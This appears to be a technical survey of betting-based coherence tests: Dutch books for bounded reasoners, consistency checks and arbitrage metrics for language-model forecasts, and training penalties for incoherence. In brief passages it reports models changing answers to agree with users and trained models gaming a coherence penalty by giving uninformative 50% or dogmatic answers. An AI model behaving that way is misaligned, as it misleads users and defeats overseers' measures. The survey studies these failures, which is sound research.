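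### Rules for a single day

Demski had earlier looked for rules that do apply to a single day. One difficulty was that bets on mathematics may never be settled. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if someone proves its sentence, with no refund otherwise. A person has credence 0.3 in each of two incompatible sentences, X and Y, and 0.7 in "X or Y". In the usual Dutch book, a bookmaker buys the X and Y tickets from this person for 60 cents in total and sells them the "X or Y" ticket for 70. But mathematicians might prove "X or Y" without ever proving either sentence alone. The person would then collect $1, owe nothing, and finish 90 cents ahead.

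The opposite book still works. If the person's credence in "X or Y" is only 0.5, the bookmaker sells them the X and Y tickets for 60 cents together and buys the "X or Y" ticket from them for 50. Any proof of X or of Y is also a proof of "X or Y", so the person always loses at least 10 cents. The credence in "X or Y" must therefore be at least the sum of the other two, but it may be higher.

Logical induction avoids this problem by valuing tickets in the open worlds instead of waiting for them to pay. In an example from Garrabrant and colleagues, the axioms prove "X or Y" but neither X nor Y. A trader buys ten tickets on X at 20 cents each and ten on Y at 30 cents each, for a total of $5. Once "X or Y" is proved, the tickets are worth at least $10 in every open world. This counts as a gain, even though none of the tickets will ever pay.

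Demski's proposed rules use a program that searches for contradictions and keeps a record of those it finds. If the record shows that "not X" leads to a contradiction, the credence in X must be 1. If it shows that X and Y contradict each other, the credence in "X or Y" must be the sum of the credences in each. These rules are close to Hacking's axioms, but they use the record in place of the person's knowledge. An outsider can therefore check whether a reasoner obeys them by reading the record.

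The rules are not strict enough, as Demski suspected, because they deal with only one or two sentences at a time. Suppose the record shows only that A, B and C can't all be true. Credences of 0.9 in each break no rule, but a bookmaker with the same record can sell the person all three tickets for $2.70, knowing that at most two will pay. Demski also argued that new search results should change credences by the usual Bayesian rule. The betting argument for this works only if the bookmaker can find out more than the reasoner has, and Demski admitted that his only justification for this assumption was that the argument depends on it.

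### Fair bets on a whole class of questions

MacFie (2017), in *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*, gives a reason not to judge credences one at a time. For any single mathematical question, the best program just prints the right answer, which takes almost no time. Limited computing power therefore makes a difference only if we judge a program by its credences on a whole class of questions.

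MacFie suggests fixing a limit on computing time and choosing the program within that limit whose credences have the best average score, such as the lowest mean squared error. The average depends on how often each question comes up. If an opponent chose the questions instead, the safest policy would be to assign 0.5 to every claim, unless the program could solve the whole problem exactly. A credence of 0.5 always has a squared error of 0.25, whereas a credence of 0.9 has a squared error of 0.81 if the claim is false.

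This standard is useful to someone designing a program, but less so to someone who has to bet. MacFie assumes an analyst who can always work out how well each program performs and acknowledges that no such analyst exists. The method also applies only to problems that a program can decide, because a bet on a sentence that the axioms neither prove nor disprove has no outcome.

MacFie then considers bookmakers with limited resources. A seller posts a price f(x) for each question x, whose ticket turns out to be worth F(x), and a buyer chooses how many tickets g(x) to buy. Over all questions of length n, the buyer gains

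Σ (F(x) − f(x)) · g(x).

Suppose the questions ask whether formulas are satisfiable, and both the seller and the buyer must use programs that run in time polynomial in the formula's length, n. MacFie derives from a 2007 theorem that, unless P = NP, some buyer can gain more than a fixed amount at infinitely many lengths. So even a buyer with no more computing power than the seller can keep finding the seller's mistakes. But the result doesn't limit the buyer's losses at other lengths, so it doesn't guarantee a safe profit. MacFie leaves open whether a seller can prevent arbitrage in the stricter sense.

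### From prices to choices

All these theories concern beliefs, but Savage's bettor also had to choose. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) develops a criterion for choices that doesn't assume logical omniscience. In each round, an agent picks one option from a set, estimates its reward, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. The agent never learns the rewards the other options would have given.

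A hypothesis is a rule that recommends an option each round and promises a reward. The agent considers a whole class of these, such as all the rules that a program can compute within some time limit. It is a boundedly rational inductive agent if it meets two conditions:

- In the long run, its estimates are not higher on average than the rewards it receives.
- If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate infinitely often, the agent must have evidence against it. The agent tests a hypothesis by taking the option it recommends. Over these tests, the sum of the rewards minus the promises must fall without limit.

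Suppose that in each round the agent can take either a sure payment, which alternates between 0.3 and 0.6, or the value of a new binary digit from very far along in π. One hypothesis always recommends the sure payment and promises that amount. The promise is always kept, so the agent can reject this hypothesis only finitely often, and the agent's estimates must eventually be at least the sure payment in every round. Another hypothesis recommends the digit and promises 0.49. If the digits are unpredictable, the rewards average 0.5 when the agent tests this hypothesis, so the agent's estimates must also eventually be at least 0.49.

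The estimates therefore eventually average at least (0.49 + 0.6)/2 = 0.545, and by the first condition the rewards must too. Hypotheses that promise 0.499, 0.4999 and so on raise this bound to 0.55. The agent can earn that much only by almost always betting on the digit when the sure payment is 0.3 and taking the payment when it is 0.6. This is the commonsense policy, whereas ordinary decision theory can only prescribe computing the digit.

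Oesterheld and colleagues prove that such agents exist by holding an auction among the hypotheses each round. The highest bidder decides what the agent does, pays its bid, and keeps the reward. A hypothesis can't bid more than its wealth, so one that bids too much for the rewards it receives runs out of money. Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance, so the agent eventually tests even unsuccessful ones again. The agent needs slightly more computing time than its hypotheses, and every agent that meets the criterion needs some extra time, except in trivial cases.

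If one option always guarantees some reward and a quick program can identify it, the agent's average reward will eventually be at least as high. An agent that can always decline a bet therefore avoids Dutch books in the long run. But this doesn't limit its total losses. If it accepted a losing bet in rounds 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, its total losses would grow without limit while its average loss per round approached zero.

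Progress can be as slow as in logical induction. In one of the allowance schemes that Oesterheld and colleagues suggest, the ith hypothesis receives 1/(n·i²) in round n. Suppose the hypothesis that recommends the digit of π is tenth on the list. It must bid more than 0.3 to outbid the sure payment, and its allowances take about six trillion rounds to add up to 0.3.

The theory also handles choices whose payoffs depend on the agent's own program. Suppose one option pays 0.5, and the other pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option and 0 otherwise. A logically omniscient agent cannot choose consistently here, because it would know which option it was going to take and would then see that the other was better. A boundedly rational inductive agent finds that the second option pays nothing whenever it takes it, and learns to take the first almost every time. *Solomonoff Induction with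 Reflective Oracles* (2026) takes up another approach to self-reference, which relies on an oracle that answers questions about programs that may consult the same oracle.

Oesterheld and colleagues explain that choosing the option with the highest expected value according to a logical inductor's prices fails because it requires judgments about what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Traders can't correct the price of a bet on the result of an option the agent never takes, because the bet is never settled. Choosing at random now and then would solve the problem, but Oesterheld and colleagues don't think rationality should require it.

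Their criterion only partly determines how two such agents play a game against each other. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would be better off if both cooperated. Two agents that meet the criterion can learn to cooperate, but they can also settle close to many other patterns of play, as long as each gets more than it could guarantee by itself. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether a modified criterion could give the agent's estimates the kind of coherence a logical inductor's prices have.

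## How can betting profits measure contradictions in a language model's forecasts?

A language model is a program trained to predict text, like those behind chatbots. If its forecasts contradict one another, a bettor who can trade at prices set by those forecasts can guarantee a profit, and the size of that profit measures the contradiction. This test doesn't require knowing the outcomes, which is useful because nobody can score a forecast about 2028 until then, and tests on past events are unreliable if the model's training text may have contained the answers.

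In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) give the example of a model that puts Argentina's chance of winning the football World Cup at 50%. To be consistent, the model must also give Argentina at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. If it gives a lower chance, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, though we can't tell which. The testers write the questions themselves, so they know how the events are related and can list the possible worlds.

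### Early tests

Fluri and colleagues put 380 forecasting questions to two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, and checked four things:

- The probabilities of an event and its opposite should add up to 1.
- Rewording a question should not change the answer.
- Forecasts of a quantity that can only fall over time, such as the men's 100-meter record, should never rise from one year to a later one. The reverse holds for quantities that can only grow.
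- Forecasts should obey Bayes' rule, so P(A | B) × P(B) should equal P(B | A) × P(A).

They scored each violation from 0 to 1 and called those above 0.2 strong. GPT-4 had strong violations on 11% of the opposites, 12.5% of the rewordings, 16% of the quantities and 59% of the Bayes' rule questions. GPT-3.5-turbo did worse on all four. Random variation between answers explained less than a fifth of the strong violations.

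Fluri and colleagues then told GPT-4 to write down the opposite of each question and answer both together. Strong violations on opposites fell to 3%, but those on rewordings rose to 17%, and consistency with Bayes' rule did not improve.

The errors also have a pattern. Zhu and Griffiths (*Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, 2024) asked four models about 24 pairs of events in 2025, such as rain and cold on a random day in England. The models' mistakes resembled those of people, whose estimates behave as if pulled toward 50%. Suppose the underlying probabilities are 0.3 for A, 0.2 for "B but not A" and 0.5 for "A or B", and each answer moves a fifth of the way toward 0.5. The answers are then 0.34, 0.26 and 0.50. A bookmaker can sell tickets on the first two for 60 cents, buy one on the third for 50, and keep 10 cents.

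Some tests don't detect this bias. The equation P(A) + P(B) = P(A and B) + P(A or B) has two terms on each side, so the pulls toward 50% cancel out. Larger models made smaller errors, but none was fully coherent.

### Generating related questions

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, automated these tests and scored every kind of contradiction in the same units. Their procedure has four steps:

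1. Collect basic questions. They took 242 from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and generated another 1,000 from news articles. All were settled between May and August 2024, after the models' training data ended.
2. Have OpenAI's GPT-4o combine these into sets of related questions, such as A, B and "A and B". It first rates how relevant the questions are to each other, to avoid asking about SpaceX's value given Sri Lanka's rice harvest.
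3. Have GPT-4o check that the relation really holds. For example, "at least half the world's people will live in Asia by 2050" doesn't imply "Asia will have at least 3 billion people", because the inference needs an assumption about world population.
4. Ask the model under test each question separately, so it can't fit one answer to another.

There are ten checks:

| Check | What the forecasts must satisfy |
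|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 |
| Paraphrase | P(A) = P(B) if A and B are equivalent |
| Consequence | P(A) ≤ P(B) if A implies B |
| And | P(A and B) is at most the smaller of P(A) and P(B), and at least P(A) + P(B) − 1 |
| Or | P(A or B) is at least the larger of P(A) and P(B), and at most their sum |
| And-or | P(A) + P(B) = P(A and B) + P(A or B) |
| But | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B but not A) |
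| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) |
| Double conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) = P(A and B and C) |
| Expected evidence | P(A) = P(A given B) × P(B) + P(A given not B) × (1 − P(B)) |

A bet on "B given A" is off if A doesn't happen.

### The arbitrage metric

At fixed prices, a bettor can multiply a sure profit by buying more tickets. The degree of incoherence solves this problem by dividing the loss by the stakes. Paleka and colleagues instead let the price move as the bettor trades. A bettor who moves a forecast from q to p receives, in dollars,

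log p − log q if the event happens, and log(1 − p) − log(1 − q) if it doesn't,

where log is the natural logarithm. These payments come from a proper scoring rule, which means that people expect to do best by moving the forecast to their own credence. The arbitrage metric is the largest total profit the bettor can guarantee by choosing new forecasts for every question in the set.

Suppose a model gives 0.5 to A and 0.6 to "not A". The bettor moves these forecasts to p and 1 − p, and gains

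- log(p/0.5) + log(p/0.4) if A happens
- log((1 − p)/0.5) + log((1 − p)/0.6) if it doesn't.

Raising p increases the first amount and reduces the second, so the guaranteed profit is largest when they are equal. This requires (p/(1 − p))² = 0.2/0.3, which gives p ≈ 0.4495.

| | Moving A from 0.5 to 0.4495 | Moving "not A" from 0.6 to 0.5505 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A happens | −10.65 cents | +11.66 cents | +1.0 cent |
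| A doesn't happen | +9.62 cents | −8.61 cents | +1.0 cent |

In general, if the forecasts are q for A and r for "not A", the profit is

−2 log(√(q(1 − r)) + √((1 − q)r)).

Small contradictions earn the bettor very little. Forecasts of 0.5 for A and 0.51 for not-A yield only about a hundredth of a cent. The metric is stricter near 0 and 1. Forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 yield 5.7 cents, more than 0.5 and 0.6 do, although both pairs have sums that are 0.10 away from 1. This seems right, because 0.89 for A implies an 11% chance that A won't happen, while the forecast for not-A puts that chance at 1%. Fluri and colleagues' score for negation gives both pairs the same score.

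Paleka and colleagues count a set of forecasts as failing a check if the profit is at least 1 cent, roughly the profit in the example. Profit is in the same units for every check, so they can also combine the results.

### The frequentist metric

A forecaster with a perfectly coherent picture of the world might still give slightly incoherent answers. Suppose it estimates each probability by running a simulation n times and counting how often the event happens. If it runs new simulations for every question, chance alone will make the answers disagree a little. The frequentist metric compares the disagreement with what chance would produce. For negation it is

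|P(A) + P(not A) − 1| / √(P(A)(1 − P(A)) + P(not A)(1 − P(not A)) + 0.001),

where the 0.001 prevents division by zero. Forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6 score about 0.143. The limit is 0.129, which is 2.58 standard deviations for a forecaster that runs 400 simulations, so this pair fails. Forecasts of 0.5 and 0.59 just pass.

This metric gives contradictions a statistical meaning, and for the more complicated checks it accounts for how errors in several forecasts combine. But Paleka and colleagues chose the figure of 400 to match the 1-cent limit, and did not estimate it from any model's answers.

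In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) measured the variation by asking questions in three wordings. Two recent models, GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, contradicted themselves by the same average amount. GLM's contradictions mostly changed with the wording, so averaging several answers would reduce them. Gemini's persisted more across wordings, and averaging would not remove them.

### Do more coherent models forecast better?

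Paleka and colleagues tested versions of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1, o1-mini and o1-preview. They tested some of these both with and without instructions to reason before answering. The models date from 2024, so their scores don't describe the models available in late 2026. On questions from the forecasting sites, o1-mini failed 58% of the negation checks, 41% of the conditional checks and 24% of the "and" checks.

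The researchers then compared contradictions with accuracy, which they measured with the Brier score. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, so a positive correlation in the table means models with more contradictions tended to be less accurate.

| Check | Forecasting sites, arbitrage | Forecasting sites, frequentist | News, arbitrage | News, frequentist |
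|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| And | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| Negation | 0.60 | 0.67 | −0.36 | −0.13 |
| Or | 0.14 | 0.24 | −0.24 | −0.31 |
| All ten checks | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.49 | 0.66 |

The conditional check predicted accuracy well on both sets of questions, but on the news questions, models that did worse on the negation and "or" checks tended to forecast more accurately. The models' error rates on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with the Brier score. So the combined arbitrage metric was only slightly better than MMLU at predicting accuracy, and the frequentist metric was clearly better. The comparison covers few models and leaves out any that did worse than always answering 50%.

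The correlation is partly due to better models being better at both tasks. Andrews and Sarkar searched a whole set of forecasts for Dutch books instead of testing selected relations, and they also found that more coherent models tended to be more accurate.

Potash found a similar connection within each of seven models. The answers that conflicted most with a model's other answers also tended to be further from the truth. Some of this connection is unavoidable, because if two estimates of the same probability are far apart, at least one must be far from the truth.

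Paleka and colleagues published 3,000 sets of questions about what will happen by 2028, to test forecasts that can't be scored yet. GPT-4o failed 49% of the negation checks and 66% of the conditional checks.

### Removing the arbitrage

The bettor's new forecasts don't contradict one another, so they are a natural replacement for the originals. Paleka and colleagues built a program, ArbitrageForecaster, that makes this replacement. Given a question, it generates related questions, asks the model all of them, calculates the bettor's best forecasts and returns the one for the original question. In the example, it would change the forecast for A from 0.5 to about 0.45.

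One round doesn't guarantee consistency. Suppose a model gives 0.5 to a question, 0.6 to a paraphrase of it, and 0.7 to a paraphrase of the paraphrase. The program combines the first two and returns about 0.55 for the original question. For the first paraphrase, it combines the last two and returns about 0.65. These answers still differ, so the researchers applied the program repeatedly. They used only a few checks because using all ten takes 49 requests to a language model per question, and four nested rounds would cost about $2,500 per question.

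The table shows average arbitrage profits, in dollars, for GPT-4o mini on news questions, before any correction and after four rounds of correction on one check.

| | Original | Corrected on negation | Corrected on paraphrase | Corrected on expected evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.036 | 0.004 | 0.024 | 0.025 |
| Paraphrase | 0.013 | 0.005 | 0.002 | 0.005 |
| Expected evidence | 0.015 | 0.007 | 0.012 | 0.007 |
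| And | 0.006 | 0.035 | 0.004 | 0.001 |
| Conditional | 0.062 | 0.131 | 0.071 | 0.040 |
| All ten checks | 0.030 | 0.046 | 0.026 | 0.017 |
| Brier score | 0.185 | 0.201 | 0.175 | 0.173 |

Correcting on negation nearly eliminated negation contradictions, but it doubled the profit on the conditional check and made the forecasts less accurate. For example, if a model gives 0.4 to A, 0.4 to "not A", 0.5 to "B given A" and 0.2 to "A and B", the conditional check holds, since 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. Correcting on negation raises A to 0.5, and the check then fails because 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, while "A and B" is still 0.2.

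Correcting on expected evidence did better, lowering average profits on all ten checks and improving accuracy a little. But the share of failed negation checks rose from 43% to 53%, and Paleka and colleagues conclude that the method doesn't reliably improve accuracy or results on checks it doesn't target.

This is consistent with the theorem that some coherent credences are always closer to the truth than incoherent ones, because the theorem concerns the total score over all the questions, and ArbitrageForecaster keeps only one of the corrected forecasts. In the example with forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6, if A happens, the correction improves the forecast for "not A" by slightly more than it worsens the forecast for A, so someone who uses only the forecast for A gets a less accurate one.

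In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) compared other corrections using a GPT-5.1 system that searches the news. They tested opposites, complete lists of alternatives, and chains of events in which each event implies the next.

| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in violations on opposites and alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Project the forecasts onto a consistent set | −2.8% | −100% |
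| Ask an untrained language model to reconcile them | +4.0% | −100% |
| Average ten runs of the original system | −6.6% | −42% |
| Train a model to reconcile them by reading the reasoning behind each | −9.3% | −86% |

Without the reasoning, the trained model improved the Brier score by only 2.7%. The reasons behind conflicting forecasts can help identify which one to change, which is impossible from the numbers alone. Averaging ten runs also improved accuracy more than projection did, but left most of the contradictions in place.

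Training for accuracy can reduce contradictions too. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on about 52,000 questions generated from news articles. Its short-term forecasts became more accurate, and its long-term forecasts became more consistent. Dragonevskiy penalized models for arbitrage during training, but a separate term rewarding accurate probabilities produced a meaningful share of the improvement on negation.

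### What selected checks can miss

Paleka and colleagues point out that a model can pass the negation, paraphrase and expected evidence checks by answering 50% to every question. Those answers also pass the consequence, "and", "or" and "and-or" checks, and fail only "but" and the two conditional checks. A model trained to pass the easier checks might therefore learn to give uninformative answers. Paleka and colleagues suggest having an opponent choose checks that the model is likely to fail.

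Forecasts can also pass every check on small groups of questions and still be incoherent together. In the earlier example, three finalists for one job each have a 50% chance. Suppose that, for every pair of finalists, the model also gives a 0% chance that both get the job and a 100% chance that one of them does. Its forecasts for any two finalists are then coherent, but a set of bets on all three still guarantees a profit. A consequence check would reveal the conflict if it compared "the first or second gets the job" with "the third doesn't", but someone would have to generate that pair.

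The results also depend on which questions are asked. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found that most models did very well on checks for outcomes that exclude each other and for outcomes that imply each other. Potash's seven models also passed simple checks, including the negation check, in almost every case. Potash then gave them records from which they had to infer something unstated, such as whether a news source was careful, and asked how likely one of the source's reports was to be true. The models also estimated how likely the source was to be careful, and how likely the report was to be true if the source was careful and if it wasn't.

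Combining these estimates should give the same answer as asking the question directly. For GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, the two answers differed by less than 2 percentage points on average. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro had larger contradictions, which persisted when Potash reworded the questions. A test that checked only negation would have missed these contradictions.

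## How exploitable are language models' forecasts, and why?

Language models' forecasts range from nearly coherent to easily exploitable. In a study from September 2026, Andrews and Sarkar found that a bettor could guarantee an average profit of 0.2 cents per dollar staked against the most coherent of 15 models, and 20 cents against the least coherent. Nobody could trade at these prices, so the profits only measure incoherence. Difficult logic didn't cause the incoherence, since one model's contradictions almost disappeared when it answered all the related questions together.

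### Fourteen questions about one stock

Andrews and Sarkar drew 50 trading days from August to December 2025 and picked two stocks for each, which gave them 100 cases. In each case, the model saw the stock's previous 60 daily returns, but not the company's name, and had to forecast the next day's return. The return could fall in one of four ranges, in units of the stock's recent standard deviation:

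- below −1
- from −1 to 0
- from 0 to 1
- 1 or above

These ranges produce 14 events that are neither impossible nor certain: four single ranges, six pairs and four triples. Andrews and Sarkar asked the model about each event in a separate session, so its context didn't include its other answers. They chose this format because people usually ask models questions in separate conversations.

The probabilities of the four ranges must add up to 1, and each of the other ten probabilities must be the sum of some of these four. A linear program finds the bets that guarantee the largest profit whichever of the four outcomes occurs, with total stakes limited to $1.

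In one especially incoherent case, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a return from −1 to 0 and 0.3833 to a return from 0 to 1. These add up to 0.7833, but the model gave 0.8167 to a return from −1 to 1. The bettor buys a third of a $1 ticket on each of the two smaller ranges, for 26.11 cents in total, and sells a third of a ticket on the combined range for 27.22 cents. The payouts cancel whatever the stock does, so the bettor keeps 1.11 cents. The profit matches the forecasts' distance from coherence, since changing each forecast by 1.11 percentage points would make them agree.

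### Coherence and accuracy

Andrews and Sarkar ran most of their experiments on GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. It was the most coherent of the 15 models. Betting against its forecasts guaranteed an average profit of 0.2 cents per dollar. The profit was at least 0.1 cents in 48 of the 100 cases and at least 1 cent in six. Rounding to four decimal places could explain at most 0.005 cents of profit.

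Mistral Small 3.2 was the least coherent, at 19.9 cents. Making its 14 forecasts coherent would, on average, require changing at least one of them by about 20 percentage points.

Accuracy varied much less. The models' Brier scores, where lower is better, ranged from 0.197 to 0.216. Three simple strategies help put these numbers in context:

| Forecaster | Guaranteed profit per dollar staked | Brier score |
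|---|---|---|
| Answers 50% to every question | 25 cents | 0.250 |
| Gives each range 25% and adds | 0 | 0.214 |
| Is always certain of one range, and right on 40% of days | 0 | 0.343 |
| The 15 models | 0.2 to 19.9 cents | 0.197 to 0.216 |

Someone who answers 50% to every question will pay a total of 50 cents for a quarter of a ticket on each of the four ranges, and get back only 25 cents. Mistral Small 3.2 was almost as exploitable. The least accurate model did slightly worse than someone who gives every range the same chance without looking at the stock's history.

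The third row illustrates Andrews and Sarkar's warning that a dogmatic forecaster is perfectly coherent. On days when this forecaster picks the wrong range, eight of its 14 forecasts are completely wrong, but the forecasts never contradict one another.

None of the 15 models behaved like this, and the more coherent ones tended to be more accurate. The rank correlation between the two measures was 0.91, where 1 would mean the same order on both. Guaranteed profit showed a statistically significant difference in 101 of the 105 possible pairs of models, while the Brier score did so in only 32. Some models' training data may have included the actual returns, which could have improved their accuracy. A model that had memorized the returns perfectly would also be perfectly coherent.

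Andrews and Sarkar also asked GPT-OSS-120B about a single day's return two, five or ten years later, and the guaranteed profit was between 0.7 and 0.8 cents per dollar.

The study included Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but not newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. Those two newer models were the most coherent of the seven that Potash tested on a different task in October 2026.

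### Linked questions

GPT-OSS-120B's forecasts were more exploitable when the questions linked two stocks. Andrews and Sarkar showed the model both stocks' histories and asked about each stock separately, then about the 16 ways to combine their ranges. The combined questions raised the guaranteed profit by about 0.24 cents per dollar. Questions linking several days had a similar effect.

Part of this increase is automatic, because a bettor who can bet on more questions never does worse. Andrews and Sarkar therefore also compared sets that all had eight questions. Each set had four questions about one stock's ranges and four joint questions about both stocks. In the "linked" sets, the joint questions might be whether stock A falls below −1 while stock B lands in each of its ranges. Those four probabilities must add up to the probability that stock A falls below −1. In the "dispersed" sets,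 the joint questions covered different ranges of stock A, so their probabilities didn't have to satisfy such a sum.

The linked sets were more exploitable, by about 0.1 cents per dollar for two stocks and 0.2 cents for two days. This could happen even if linked questions were no harder for the model, because forecasts made separately, each with some error, will conflict more when they have to satisfy more equations.

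### Irrelevant remarks

Andrews and Sarkar also added short remarks from the person requesting the forecast. "I had coffee this morning, by the way" significantly increased incoherence, as did remarks about a phone battery at 70%, money invested in the company, and fear about what the stock might do. The largest effects came from the remark that the person felt "really optimistic about this" and the remark that their gut feeling put the probability at around 70%. Remarks like these could make the forecasts about ten times as exploitable.

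Even a small influence can make a model's forecasts exploitable. Suppose the mention of 70% moves each of a model's initially coherent forecasts a twentieth of the way toward 0.7. Its forecasts for the four ranges, which should add up to 1, now add up to 1.09. A bettor can sell the model a quarter of a ticket on each range for a total of 27.25 cents, pay out 25 cents whichever range is correct, and keep 2.25 cents.

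The remark about a gut feeling also gives the model different evidence in each session. In one session, the person thinks there is a 70% chance that the return will be below −1, and in another, a 70% chance that it won't. A model that gives this opinion some weight could be reasonable in both sessions and still contradict itself, but this doesn't justify being influenced by the mention of coffee.

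Telling the model how many of the 60 past returns fell in each range made its forecasts more coherent, but instructing it to count them itself made them much less coherent. Adding the company's name increased incoherence slightly, and adding a news headline as well increased it a lot. This may be because the model works from the same counts in every session when it is given them, but can reach a different result each time it counts returns or interprets a headline itself.

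### Is this ignorance of logic?

Avoiding these contradictions takes only addition, unlike resolving a person's uncertainty about Peirce's Law or a remote digit of π. GPT-OSS-120B can evidently do the addition, because when it answered all 14 questions in one session, the remaining incoherence was about what rounding would produce.

Seeing related questions together seems to have made the model's answers more coherent. Asking about an event and its opposite together reduced incoherence, while pairing two events with little logical connection increased it. Random variation caused little of the incoherence, since 95% of the model's answers were identical on all five attempts.

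Whether this is irrational by Hacking's standard depends on who the reasoner is. If it is the model as a whole, its answers to the joint questions suggest that it knows how the ranges are related, so its separate forecasts are incoherent. But if each session is a separate reasoner, each has posted only one price, which can't guarantee a bettor a profit on its own. The bettor makes money by comparing prices from different sessions, and no session has access to the others' prices.

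Elga and Rayo's theory fits the results more closely because it allows credences to conflict between conditions. If each session counts as a condition, the theory permits a model to contradict itself across sessions but not when it considers all 14 questions together. GPT-OSS-120B nearly meets this standard.

This may excuse the model, but it doesn't help people who rely on its forecasts. Someone who asks about a range on Monday and its two halves on Tuesday gets answers that can't all be right. A company that offered bets at these prices would lose money however we divided the model into reasoners. Andrews and Sarkar say that coherence is a property of the model's responses, and make no claim about what the model believes.

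Asking each question in a separate session only partly explains the contradictions. Potash did this too, but the models hardly contradicted themselves on simple problems whose records stated every probability. The average gap between their direct and indirect answers was at most about 1.4 percentage points for probabilities near 50%. The gap was much larger when the records described the evidence in words and the claim had several parts. On those problems, the average gap for Claude Haiku 5.5 was as large as the difference between 50% and 69%. Answers from separate sessions agree when the model can calculate them, but often disagree when it has to use judgment.

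Dragonevskiy found a similar pattern in Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model. It almost never contradicted itself about capital cities. On comparisons of mountain heights and river lengths, which it knew less well, bets on opposite and reworded statements typically guaranteed a profit of more than 40 cents per dollar staked.

Potash found no sign that longer reasoning makes answers more coherent, as it should if the main problem were unfinished calculation. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 used about 400 to 500 tokens (words or parts of words) of reasoning per answer. DeepSeek V4-Pro used almost 17,000 and was less coherent than either. This comparison alone is weak evidence, because the models differ in many other ways. But Potash also compared different wordings of the same question for each model, and the wordings that prompted longer reasoning didn't produce more coherent answers.

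### Why training leaves contradictions

Ordinary training scores each answer separately. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that this causes many failures that appear only when we compare answers, including models changing their answers to agree with the user. They accept that such training can produce consistency, given enough data and a capable enough model. Perfectly accurate probabilities would be coherent, but a model's forecasts contain errors, and scoring them one at a time does nothing to make the errors consistent with each other. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) also reports little exact coherence, and points out that nobody explicitly trains these models to keep one coherent system of probabilities.

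Dragonevskiy proves that even perfect imitation of text can produce contradictions. Suppose half of a model's training text comes from an author who asserts a claim, and half from one who denies it. The first author writes formally 60% of the time, and the second 40%. A model that predicts this text perfectly gives the claim a probability of 0.6 after a formal question, because the first author is then more likely to be writing, and 0.4 after an informal one. A bettor can buy a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true for 40 cents, sell an identical ticket for 60 cents, and make 20 cents either way.

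Dragonevskiy accepts that the model is right to use style as evidence of what the text will say next, but argues that a user's choice of style is no evidence about the claim itself. More data or a larger model wouldn't remove the conflict, because the model is already predicting the text perfectly.

This could help explain why a remark about coffee changes a forecast, but not why forecasts conflict when every session includes the same remark. In Dragonevskiy's example, the model's probabilities are coherent within each style. To explain those conflicts, the 14 questions themselves would have to act as different contexts, or the model would have to be making ordinary errors.

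### Asking and training for coherence

The simplest remedy is to ask related questions together. This worked well for GPT-OSS-120B when Andrews and Sarkar supplied all 14 questions, but a person with one question would first have to think of the related ones. Consistent answers may also be less accurate, as Yuan and colleagues found when they asked an untrained model to reconcile conflicting forecasts.

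*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes using the same linear program as a training penalty. The trainer generates events with known logical relations, asks the model for their probabilities, and penalizes it by the largest profit a bettor could guarantee by betting against those answers. This needs no human ratings. The penalty also covers everything the probability axioms require of the answers, so a model with zero penalty would pass any other coherence test on them. Andrews suggests that a second model could look for questions likely to expose contradictions.

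Andrews would give the model one role, such as weather forecaster, for each batch of questions, because it is unclear whether answers in different roles should agree. Contradictions between different wordings of the same question would still count against the model. This is stricter than allowing a separate set of credences for every session.

The method has two main limits. The linear program needs a list of the possible outcomes, and four ranges a day produce more than a million outcomes over ten days. A model could also avoid the penalty by becoming dogmatic, so Andrews recommends using the penalty alongside other training signals.

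Pres and colleagues propose a more general version, in which groups of answers are scored during training for any kind of consistency, not just coherent probabilities. They warn that a model might avoid contradictions by giving unhelpfully cautious answers, and that too much consistency could hurt performance on tasks where answers should depend on context.

Dragonevskiy's training experiments show that these risks are real. A small model was trained to answer true-or-false questions and penalized for the arbitrage profits its answers allowed. The penalty nearly eliminated contradictions between its answers about claims and their opposites, but in two of the four runs the model did no better than chance on simple reasoning questions. It could avoid the penalty by assigning 50% to every claim, or by assigning extreme probabilities that were consistent with one another but not with the facts.

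Adding a penalty for inaccurate probabilities made the training much more stable. Eight of ten runs then met Dragonevskiy's standard, and the model was slightly more accurate than one trained without either penalty. A bettor's average profit from comparing two question formats was about 4 cents per dollar, down from 12 without the penalties. The same settings worked less well on a larger model, where one of four runs ended close to chance on factual questions. Yuan and colleagues trained their reconciling model with a similar combination, giving roughly equal weight to accuracy, consistency and staying close to the original forecasts.

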